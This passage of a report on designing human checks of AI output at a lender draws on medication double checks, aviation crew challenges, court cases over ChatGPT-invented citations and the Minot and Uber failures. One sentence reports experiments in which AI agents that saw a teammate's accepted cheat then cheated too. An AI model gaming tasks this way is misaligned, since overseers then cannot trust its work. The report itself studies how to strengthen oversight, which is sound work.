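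Both groups had uncovered nearly all of every board, searched for equally long and said they felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues think that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. The study is small, but it suggests that a lender can't measure a checker's attention by how long the accounts were open on screen. It also means that the lending team already has a first inspector, the AI tool, before it adds a person.

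### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses did at least some of the check almost every time, but only 36 of the checks (1.0%) were independent.

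In 92.5% of cases, the double check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. If a nurse says "this should be 5 millilitres, can you check?", a colleague is likely to look for a 5 on the syringe rather than work out the dose. Where the rules required a double check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

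Double checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses *chose* to do them, which is awkward for anyone writing a compulsory rule. Nurses double-checked 416 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps these nurses had a particular doubt, which gave their colleague something definite to look for. Or perhaps nurses who ask for optional checks are more careful. Westbrook and colleagues only observed what happened, so the study can't separate these explanations. The first is plausible enough that the lender should let people ask for a second look at any loan, as well as requiring one for some. Whoever asks can pass on the question ("is this revenue likely to recur?") without the answer they suspect.

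The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double checks in hospitals prevent more errors than single checks. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. Most of the evidence is therefore about double checks as nurses usually do them, and doesn't show what two independent checks could achieve.

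A double check can miss an error even when the checkers discuss the step that contains it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were present when two nurses did the double check and that still reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* recounts an older comparison that did favour double checks. It found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, though the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. If these checks took as long as the ones on the children's wards, nurses would have spent about 124 hours on double checks for each error avoided. This is only a rough guide, because the error rates and the checking time come from different hospitals.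 Double checks could be well worth the time for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but a terrible use of it for a vitamin.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip double checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations. An organisation that requires two people to check AI output but has only enough staff for one should expect people to skip the second check too.

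### Three approvals at Citibank

Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders got past three people because of how the bank's software handled interest. To send about $7.8 million in interest, the software had to process the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it. The user had to fill in three fields on the screen to send the principal to an internal account and keep it inside the bank.

According to the trial court's 2021 judgment, the person who entered the payment filled in only one of the three fields. A colleague checked the entry, and a senior manager, who also believed that one field was enough, gave the final approval. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. About $894 million went out, and nobody noticed until the next day.

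If three checkers each caught 60% of errors and their misses were unrelated, they would let only 6.4% through. Here, the second and third approvals gave almost no protection, because everyone relied on the same belief about the software. Social loafing isn't needed to explain this, since the manager could have studied the screen for an hour and still approved the payment.

A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed too. Extra people can even make things worse. In a 2004 calculation cited by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, Scott Sagan showed that if each added person makes the others about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

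Asking a different question would have been more useful than adding another approval. A checker who asked only how much money was about to leave the bank and how much interest was due wouldn't have needed to understand the three fields. But the software would have had to show the total, which is a good reason to design the second check before choosing who will do it.

### Designing the second check

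The second checker shouldn't see the first one's answer before giving their own. The lender's software already hides the AI tool's recommendation until a checker has saved an answer, and it could hide the first checker's form as well. The evidence for hiding the first answer is mixed. Doing so made little difference in Cymek's image searches, but it prevented loafing among people with several tasks, and almost none of the ward checks that failed to reduce errors were independent. Hiding the form also takes very little extra work once the software exists.

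Hiding the checkers' answers from each other will produce more open disagreements, so the lender needs to decide in advance how to handle them. If both checkers are careful and their misses are unrelated, one will object and the other approve in an average of 4.8 of the 10 seriously wrong cases each week. If the more confident person wins these arguments, the lender could lose most of the second checker's benefit. A better rule is to put the loan on hold when either checker objects and cites a page, until both have opened that page. If they still disagree, a third person decides. This will also delay some good loans, which the lender should count as a drawback.

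Each checker should also answer a different question. One could ask whether the accounts support the recommendation, while the other asks what would stop the borrower from repaying and looks in bank statements or the public register of companies. The second checker might then find a debt that the accounts leave out, which a second reading of the accounts could not reveal.

Checkers who specialise give less attention to each other's areas, but together they can still catch most errors. Suppose half of the serious errors concern the figures and half concern the borrower's prospects, and each checker catches 80% of the errors in their own half and 20% in the other. Each would catch 50% of all errors alone, but together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), the same as two people who each catch 60% of everything.

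Giving each checker a separate question may also help with motivation. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* describes laboratory and field studies in which people worked harder in groups, mainly when they felt that the others depended on them. Checkers are less likely to feel indispensable if they are repeating what a competent colleague has just done.

The record should show what each person found. A joint approval with two signatures resembles the team result in Cymek's 2018 experiment, where pairs did no better than people working alone. The lender could save each form under the checker's own name and have a manager discuss a few of them with that person every month. The discussion should cover the evidence, not how often the checker disagreed with the tool or the other checker. Otherwise, checkers may start to disagree for show, as the freelancers on Upwork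 did when they turned down good advice.

Finally, the lender should drop the second check where it adds too little. For a loan that could lose £20,000, raising the catch rate from 60% to 84% is worth £96 (0.02 × 0.24 × £20,000), well above the second check's £15 cost. If both checkers relax and each catches only 40% of errors, the gain falls to £16, barely more than the cost. If they stay careful but tend to miss the same errors, the second check is worth about £34.

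A second check pays for itself on loans that could lose more than £3,125 if both checkers are careful and their misses are unrelated, or more than £18,750 if both are relaxed. The lender doesn't know which pair it has, so it would be sensible to start by second-checking only the 200 largest loans each week. Those second checks would cost £3,000 a week, which might be better spent on giving the first checkers more time if they are badly rushed.

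### A second AI as the checker

Many organisations would rather use another AI system to check AI output than pay another person to do it. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that UK business leaders are already doing this. In the GWI survey behind the article, 56% said they had based at least one major decision on AI output they later found to be wrong or misleading. The article's headline calls AI cross-checking "an accident waiting to happen", which seems too harsh for some uses.

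A second model is well suited to tedious comparisons. It can compare every figure in 500 recommendations with the accounts, recalculate the totals and flag claims that have no source. In a law firm, it could look up each judgment in a legal database and flag any that don't exist or don't contain the quoted passage. These checks work because they compare the output with something that neither model wrote. Ordinary software can do some of them more reliably, and a person can quickly confirm what the model or the software finds.

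A second model is much less useful when it is prone to the same errors as the first. If the tool counted an insurance payout as revenue because the accounts describe it vaguely, another copy of the same model may well make the same mistake. A model from a different company might not, but it still can't find a director's loan if nobody gave it the document that mentions the loan. Asking "is this recommendation right?" also makes the second model more likely to follow the first one's reasoning. It is better to give it the original documents and a separate question, as with a human checker.

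Seeing another model's work can also spread bad habits. In Vaid's experiments, nearly all the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too. Those agents were doing tasks rather than reviewing them, but a lender would still be unwise to show its AI reviewer a file of past approvals as examples of good work.

A cheap AI check can be worth having even if it misses most errors. Suppose a second model shares so many of the tool's blind spots that it catches only 20% of the serious errors, and that its misses are unrelated to the human checker's. A careful person would catch 60% alone and 68% with the model (1 − 0.4 × 0.8). On a £20,000 loan, those eight extra points are worth £32, and running the model might cost a few pence.

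The gain disappears if the person relaxes because a model has already checked. If the human catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, the two together catch 60% (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), which is what the lender's human checker caught alone before. The students who followed the robot searched for just as long as the others, which suggests that this could happen without anyone noticing.

Frequent false alarms could also tire checkers, who may soon start dismissing flags without opening the file. If the second model wrongly flags 5% of the 490 sound recommendations, checkers will see about 25 false alarms a week for every 2 real errors.

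Colleagues may not regard an AI's approval as a review, and they would have a point. "Another model checked it" doesn't show that the sender has read the work or could defend it, and could sound like another way of leaving the reading to someone else. A model also can't answer to the credit committee for a bad loan. Nor will a second model satisfy a legal requirement for two people, such as the one the EU's AI Act will impose for biometric identification.

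Code review is a sensible example to follow, because software firms run their automated tests first and don't call them a review. The lender could likewise run its figure comparisons first and return any mismatches to the sender. The checker would then get the corrected file without a green tick to show that it had passed. If the second model also comments on whether the loan is a good idea, the software should hide those comments until every human checker has saved an answer.

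## Making it safe to challenge a recommendation

A checker who finds the insurance payout in the bakery's accounts may still have to tell the director who wants the loan approved. Safety researchers use the term *authority gradient* for the difference in rank or perceived expertise that makes a junior person reluctant to question a senior one. Much of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, where voice recorders let investigators reconstruct who spoke up and when.

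### A crew that ran out of fuel

On 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear came down with an unusual jolt and the light to confirm that the gear was locked did not come on. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew investigated and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. When he proposed to stay up for another 15 minutes, the flight engineer told him that this would leave them very low on fuel, but the captain carried on. The engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft came down about six miles from the airport, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

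The flight engineer did speak up about the fuel, but he left the captain to work out that they had to land. Neither he nor the first officer insisted on landing while there was still time.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later looked for patterns in 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including this one, in which it had named the crew's actions as a cause or a contributing factor. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) counted 302 errors. Of these, 70 were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70 failures. In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged error was one the NTSB had already identified as a cause of the accident.

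The NTSB couldn't tell how many of these people had missed the error and how many had noticed it but kept quiet. It also studied only accidents, so the count doesn't show how often a challenge prevents one.

The NTSB recorded a failure to challenge for 11 of the 73 procedural errors (15%), but for 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions (55%), such as continuing with a bad approach. A first officer can easily point out that the captain forgot to switch on the transponder, because the omission is not open to dispute. Telling the captain to abandon a landing is harder, because the first officer has to decide that the captain's judgement is wrong, pick a moment to say so, and accept that it may sound like a challenge to the captain's authority. Most of the unchallenged decision errors (20 of 28) were also failures to act, which give no clear signal of when to speak.

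"Page 12 shows an insurance payout" is like the transponder, and "we shouldn't lend to this bakery" is like the landing. A checker will find it much easier to object to the loan after pointing out the payout.

People can defer to apparent expertise as well as to rank. In December 1990, a DC-9 taxied by mistake onto an active runway in Detroit, where another airliner hit it. The NTSB's explanation included "a virtual reversal of roles" between the pilots. The captain, who had just returned from a long absence, had deferred to a first officer who seemed to know the airport better. In an office, people may defer in the same way to a colleague who is good with AI tools.

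### Scripts for speaking up

The Portland crash helped persuade airlines to train crews in what became known as *crew resource management*. It teaches captains to ask for and use information from everyone on board, and junior crew members to speak up. United began its programme in 1981. The training produced or adopted several kinds of script.

In *challenge and response*, one pilot reads out each item on a checklist, and the other checks it and answers. Nobody takes offence, because the checklist prompts the question. But somebody has to start the checklist, and in 6 of the 10 take-off accidents that the NTSB reviewed, the crew had skipped a checklist or done it inadequately while taxiing.

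Airlines also set fixed limits on an aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration at certain heights during an approach, such as 500 feet above the ground. If the aircraft is outside those limits, the crew must break off the landing. The first officer can then cite the limit without criticising the captain's flying. This doesn't always work either. In two of the accidents, the captain carried on outside the limits at more than one of these heights.

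Under the *two-challenge rule*, a crew member who has raised a concern twice without an adequate answer from the captain takes over the controls. In hospital versions of the rule, the person usually calls in someone else after the second attempt. *Graded wording* helps people become gradually more direct. One version, widely taught in American hospitals, goes from "I'm concerned" to "I'm uncomfortable" and then to "this is a safety issue", which means stop.

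Crews still didn't always use their training. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, analysed 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found that pilots' performance was a partial cause of about 30%. In at least a third of those, the pilots had not correctly applied the principles of crew resource management. Nobody can count the accidents the training prevented, so these figures are weak evidence about how well it works.

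### Whether training changes what people say

Medicine offers better tests, because researchers can stage a mistake in a simulated operating theatre and watch who objects. The results are mixed.

Pian-Smith and colleagues taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule as a way of combining advocacy ("I think the dose is too high") with inquiry ("how do you see it?"). *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that the trainees then challenged other physicians more often and more effectively in simulations. Raemer and colleagues ran a similar workshop for anaesthetists and found no statistically significant change. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, which compares the two studies, adds that Pian-Smith's team had told participants to expect chances to practise speaking up, and had expected this to produce much higher scores. The improvement may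 be larger than a hospital would ordinarily see.

In both studies, people were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse, who fetches equipment and keeps records during an operation. Fear of a superior can't explain this. The review suggests that participants didn't appreciate the nurse's role. An employer that trains only junior staff to challenge their superiors would miss this problem.

Other studies mostly measured what people felt or intended. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a review from 2014, covers two studies in which the behaviour of junior doctors improved after training, and three in which more people *felt* able to speak up. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* reports that when surgical teams held structured briefings during operations, scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff found it easier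 to speak up, but junior doctors reported no change. Average ratings were between 5.8 and 6.3 out of 7, which left little room to improve. Anaesthesia and circulating staff found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, when it presumably matters most.

People also probably overstate how willing they are to speak up, because it is easy to say so on a questionnaire. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors written scenarios about colleagues' mistakes. Depending on the details, between 74% and 96% said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription.

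Junior staff who object often do so indirectly. In the simulation behind *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, obstetricians followed a script containing five deliberate errors of judgement or lapses in professionalism, without the rest of the team knowing. The people with less authority mostly challenged them indirectly. Cancer staff interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* also described using questions, gestures and other signals, especially in front of patients, but these didn't always work. A hint can be a sensible way to begin when a colleague is next to you and can see your face, but in an email, a hint such as "are we happy with the revenue figures?" may get only a one-word reply.

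The case for scripts is reasonable but not strong. They take an hour or two of practice and sometimes change what people say, but an organisation shouldn't rely on them alone.

### Trusted colleagues and false citations

Court records from the United States show a different failure, which speaking-up training would not have fixed.

In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a passenger sued an airline in New York, and his lawyer asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. Several of the cases it gave him did not exist. The lawyer wasn't admitted to the federal court, so a colleague signed the filing that cited them. According to Castel's (2023) order on sanctions, the colleague read the filing for style and didn't open any of the cases, because he trusted the lawyer, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

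The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cited cases. The colleague forwarded their reply, unread, to the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, who didn't tell him what it said. When Judge Castel demanded copies of the cases, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT prepared the response and took it to his colleague, 20 feet down the corridor. The colleague signed it, and Castel found no evidence that he had asked any questions. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 (ABA Journal, *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*). Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem after the airline's reply.

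Rank mattered more in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama about two court filings by the law firm Butler Snow. A lawyer drafted the filings and sent them to a supervising partner, who added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The drafter corrected the grammar and filed the documents. He told the court that he did not typically check citations added by his supervisors, and the head of the practice group said he would not have expected the drafter to. The head had skimmed one of the drafts and replied within about 15 minutes, partly because the partner had already reviewed it.

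Since June 2023, the firm's policy had required lawyers to get written permission before using this kind of AI for research and to check the results fully. But junior lawyers still customarily left a senior lawyer's citations unchecked. At a hearing, the firm said it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify whatever they sign, even when it comes from someone senior. Two months later, the court publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but it did not sanction the firm.

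A decent record supported their trust. Another law firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings involving these lawyers or two of their colleagues and found no other invented case. Someone who had spot-checked the partner's citations for two years would probably have found no problems and might well have stopped checking.

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, describes five lawyers who signed two documents containing citations or quotations that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer, who had 30 years' experience, had added the made-up material while his mother and aunt were dying. Two others signed without reading either document. A local lawyer received the drafts on the day they were due and read them, but didn't look up any of the cases because nothing seemed suspicious.

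The fifth was a junior lawyer at another firm. His superiors had asked him for small edits to the senior lawyer's draft and didn't expect him to review the law. The court found that they had put him in "an untenable position" and that the arrangement created "a difficult power differential". He had still broken the rule by signing, but the court imposed no further sanction on him. The fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026).

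In all of these cases, colleagues of the person who used ChatGPT missed the false citations because they never checked them, rather than because they were afraid to speak up. An hour of practice with graded wording wouldn't have helped the junior lawyer in Kansas, because his job was to add exhibit numbers and he had nothing to be concerned about until he opened the cases. Before scripts could be useful, he needed a rule that required somebody to open the cases, whoever had written the draft.

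### What doesn't carry over from the cockpit

Pilots share the danger of a mistake, so a first officer who keeps quiet about the fuel may die within the hour. That gives first officers a selfish reason to speak up. A loan officer's self-interest favours keeping quiet about a director's bad loan, because the loan officer may have changed jobs before the borrower defaults.

Crews also change often. An airline captain usually has little say over a first officer's pay, and next week the first officer may be flying with someone else. A director may write the loan officer's appraisal for the next ten years. (Changing crews has its own problems. In 11 of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first day together. In the New York and Alabama cases, people failed to check because they had worked together for so long.)

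Airlines can define many errors in advance as deviations in altitude or speed. Some lending errors can be defined this way too, but whether a bakery will still have customers in three years is a matter of opinion that a script can't settle. Challenging a recommendation is also harder by email, which has no tone of voice and leaves a record that either side can bring up later.

Offices have a large advantage over cockpits because they can usually wait. An aircraft burns fuel while the crew argues, so the two-challenge rule has to end with someone taking the controls. A lender can delay a loan until tomorrow, and a junior employee will find it much easier to ask for a pause than to overrule the boss.

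### Psychological safety and appointed dissenters

A script gives people the words, but they also want to know what will happen to them afterwards. Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, defines *psychological safety* as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as asking a basic question or admitting a mistake. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at an American manufacturer, she found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help, and that teams that did so tended to perform better. This is a correlation, and teams that perform well may also find it easier to feel safe.

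In her earlier work on medication errors, Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer errors, but they had *higher* rates of detected errors. A researcher who didn't know the error rates visited the units and judged how openly staff discussed mistakes, and these judgements closely matched the rates. Edmondson concluded that the open units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. A lender that makes challenges safe should likewise expect more of them, and it would be a shame if the board took the increase as a sign that the lending team was getting worse.

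Some organisations try to get around fear by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the proposal. Nobody can hold the objections against a person who was told to make them, but they are also easier to ignore. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with more and better ideas when they faced a genuine dissenter than when they faced an appointed devil's advocate. In a related experiment, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

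The participants were discussing short cases with strangers, and their careers didn't depend on the outcome. A devil's advocate may still be better than nobody. An older review by Charles Schwenk found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that relied on an expert's recommendation alone. But a lender that appoints someone to argue against the AI tool shouldn't conclude that it has dealt with dissent.

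The lender's form avoids part of this problem because checkers give their own answer and how sure they are, so an entry like "decline, 70% sure" is what the checker really thinks. Filling in the field for the most likely reason the loan would fail is more like playing devil's advocate. Everyone has to do it, even for an excellent loan, so colleagues will learn to discount what it says. A checker with a real worry should therefore raise it with the sender as well as writing it in that field.

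### "Effective challenge" in American banking

Bank regulators in the United States reached a similar conclusion about mathematical models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to subject their models to *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get something changed. Challengers need enough competence to understand the model. They also need incentives to challenge it properly, which is easier if they didn't build it and their pay doesn't depend on its approval. Finally, they need influence, because otherwise the model's owners can ignore their criticism.

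The junior lawyer in Kansas was presumably competent to look up a judgment, but he had little incentive to question a senior colleague's draft and no obvious influence over it.

The regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still includes effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. Incentives are no longer a separate condition, though the guidance still mentions them as a possible conflict of interest between the teams that develop and validate models.

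The new version gives less support to someone who checks AI output. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although banks are still expected to use their own risk management to decide what controls these tools need. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of AI, including these tools.

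The three conditions from 2011 are still a good test of a checking rule. Most organisations are reasonably good at ensuring that checkers are competent, because they can see when someone can't read a balance sheet. They are worse at giving checkers influence, and a checker who can only "raise concerns" with the director who sent the recommendation has very little.

### Who may stop a loan

At the lender, a loan already goes on hold if a checker objects and cites a page. If the checker and sender still disagree, a third person decides. That person must not report to the sender. For a director's recommendation, it could be the head of risk, provided they can go straight to the board. The director can appeal to the board but can't release the loan alone. The checker can't reject a loan, so placing a hold is a small enough step for a junior person to take.

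The wording can follow the graded scripts, with a piece of evidence at each step.

| Step | What the checker writes | What happens to the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Page 12 shows an insurance payout. Is it included in revenue?" | It waits for an answer |
| Concern | "I'm concerned that the growth comes from the payout. Where did sales rise?" | It waits for a page that settles the question |
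| Hold | "I'm putting this on hold and sending page 12 to the head of risk." | It stops until the third person decides |

The lender could set a time limit, such as the end of the working day, after which an unanswered concern puts the recommendation on hold. Otherwise, a busy sender could get a recommendation through by not replying.

Suppose a colleague has forwarded the tool's recommendation on the bakery. The checker saves the form, sees that the tool's recommendation is different, and writes, "Page 12 shows a £45,000 insurance payout in last year's revenue. Without it, revenue fell. Did you take that into account?" The colleague replies, "The tool showed revenue growing three years running, and they've always paid us on time." This may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. The checker tries again, "I'm concerned that last year's growth came only from the payout. Can you show me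 where sales went up?" The colleague opens the accounts and writes back, "I can't. I'll ask them for this year's sales." The loan doesn't have to go on hold, and neither of them mentions whether the colleague should have spotted the payout.

Challenging the director takes more structure. He has forwarded a recommendation to lend £250,000 to a haulage company. According to the tool, the company's largest customer has a contract until 2029. A junior analyst who has read the contract writes, "Clause 8 lets the customer leave on 90 days' notice, and this customer brings in 60% of the revenue. I recommend that we don't sign until we know whether the company could repay without it." The director answers, "I've known the owner for 15 years, and he needs a decision today." She replies, "I'm still concerned about clause 8, so I'm putting the loan on hold and sending the clause to the head of risk,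 who can look at it this afternoon." The director writes, "I hadn't seen that clause. I'll tell the owner he'll hear from us tomorrow."

Some directors would reply less graciously, but the analyst's message would still work because the hold takes effect whatever the director says. She also says early on what she wants to happen, whereas the flight engineer over Portland left the captain to infer it. And she doesn't argue about the owner's character, which the director knows far more about than she does.

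### The first challenge, and the false alarms

A team will probably learn more from how its leader responds to the first challenge than from the written rule. Three hours after the judge in the Alabama case ordered the lawyers to explain the suspected fake citations at a hearing, the head of the practice group asked to be excused from attending. He admitted that he had not yet done anything to find out how far the problem went, and the judge counted the request against him. It was a Friday afternoon and he had another case to prepare. Many first challenges will come when the leader is similarly busy.

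A leader should therefore open the cited page before replying. The reply can then be short, saying what the page shows and what happens to the loan, and thanking the person for raising it. "Are you sure?" is a poor reply because the junior person has to defend themselves before anyone has looked at the evidence. If the leader made the mistake, it helps to say so where the rest of the team can see.

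Admitting an error late can still help, though not reliably. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a judge fined two lawyers and spared a third. The third had received the document at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The local lawyer in Kansas also apologised and was not spared.

Many challenges will be mistaken, and the lender should decide beforehand how many it will accept. Suppose a hold costs £500 in staff time and lost business, and a bad loan would lose £20,000. Holds on such loans then save more than they cost if more than one in 40 stops a bad loan. A checker who is wrong nine times out of ten would cost the lender £5,000 over ten holds and save it £20,000. If her manager counted those nine false alarms against her, it would be sensible for her to stop placing holds.

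After a false alarm, the third person should tell the checker which page resolved the doubt and release the loan the same day. The sender deserves a quick decision, but nobody needs to apologise. The lender should leave both false alarms and successful holds out of appraisals, just as it ignores how often checkers disagree.

If a small loan would lose only £1,250 by going bad, two in five holds would have to be right to cover the £500. A checker with a vague doubt about a loan of that size should ask the question first, and use a hold only if the answer increases the doubt.

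## Why checking fades over time, and how to renew it

The lender's rule could work well for a few months and be mostly gone a year later, without anyone deciding to drop it. This is *norm erosion*, in which a required practice gradually weakens as people depart from it in small ways and see no harm.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

Suppose a busy checker starts reading only the first few pages of the accounts and skipping the notes at the back, which saves her three minutes per loan. At worst, she now misses every serious error she would otherwise have caught, or about one for every 83 loans. If she takes the shortcut on five loans a week, she has at least a 46% chance of getting through three months without missing anything (0.988^65). She saves the three minutes every time, but if she does miss something, the loan may take two years to go bad, and by then nobody will connect it with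 the skipped notes. New checkers learn the job by watching her, so they may never find out that she is taking a shortcut.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the *normalisation of deviance*. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage to one after the second flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the seal still had enough margin, and the flights continued. Each safe return made somewhat worse damage look acceptable, until a seal failed on a cold morning in January 1986 and seven astronauts died.

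Vaughan found that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures. They wrote up the damage to the seals and discussed it in formal reviews. In 1985, managers formally restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed. So a lender can't prevent norm erosion just by making people record their exceptions.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described another way that rules lose their force. He studied how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Several units had adapted the written rules to suit their own work. The helicopters, for example, routinely entered the area before the fighters had swept it. These changes made sense to each unit and caused no disaster for about three years, but each unit still assumed that the others were following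 the written rules. Snook called this gradual departure from written procedure *practical drift*.

Practical drift could easily happen at the lender. Senders might stop comparing revenue with the accounts because a checker will do it anyway, while checkers might start to skim because they assume the sender has looked. Either habit alone would be fairly safe, but with both, nobody would read the accounts properly and neither group would realise.

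### Six nuclear warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The crew thought they were delivering 12 cruise missiles without warheads, six under each wing. Staff at Minot had changed which missiles would go, but the documents that crews used for their daily work were not updated, so one set of six still had its warheads.

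Several people should have noticed. The table draws on the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) and testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The information about the aircrew comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

| Who | What the procedure required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
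| Crew opening the storage building | Verify what every missile carries before any other work starts (about 45 minutes) | They didn't verify properly, and work on moving the missiles began during the check |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report any mismatch | Noticed that the load's number was wrong but didn't tell the supervisor |
| Scheduling office | Confirm the status of the load before letting it move | Gave permission without confirming it |
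| Convoy crew | Check what the missiles carry | Didn't check |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the missiles before accepting them | Didn't verify them |
| Aircrew | Check every missile under both wings | Checked only the side without warheads |

The bomber stood at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to move the missiles, followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then, more than 36 hours had passed without anyone knowing where the warheads were.

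The Air Force's investigation blamed poor discipline among a small group of airmen. Senator John Warner pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the investigation's other finding, a long decline in standards. The decline seems the better explanation. About 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do, and when the Defense Science Board talked to other crews, it found widespread confusion about the procedures. Some people didn't think "verify" meant physically looking.

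The practices had weakened gradually. Crews had once marked missiles without warheads by putting placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 crews at Minot were using one sheet of paper somewhere on the load. To save time, crews had begun connecting the trailer to its tow vehicle during the 45-minute check. According to the board, nobody above the base's own bomber wing had adequately reviewed such changes.

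Another change had a sensible reason. Crews handling bomber weapons stopped signing for them by serial number at each handover, although crews handling warheads for land-based missiles still did. The explanation was that those warheads regularly left the base, while bomber weapons only moved around it for exercises. But by 2007, crews were taking missiles without warheads from the same storage to aircraft that flew them off the base, so a mix-up could send a warhead off the base too. Nobody seems to have checked whether the explanation still held.

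Inspectors missed all this. The inspections had weakened along with the practices they were meant to protect. General Larry Welch, who led the board's investigation, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* that the scope of inspections had narrowed over time. A readiness inspection sometimes required a base to prepare only one aircraft.

### Uber's second operator

Managers can also remove a check deliberately, without considering everything it did. Uber's self-driving division used to put two employees in each car it tested on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It later told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

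This explanation covered only the second person's recording work. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, that person was also supposed to spot abnormal driving by the car and call out road signs. From the next seat, they could also have seen the driver pick up a phone.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

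Uber's managers could watch video from inside the cars but rarely did unless somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. After Uber removed the second operator, the video was one of the few remaining ways to tell whether a driver was watching the road, so Uber needed to check it more often. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* reports the NTSB's finding that this change made the weak oversight worse.

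A second operator might not have prevented the crash. But the division had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety, so nobody was responsible for asking what else the company would lose by removing the second operator. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber again required two people in every car.

### What people approve when an AI agent asks

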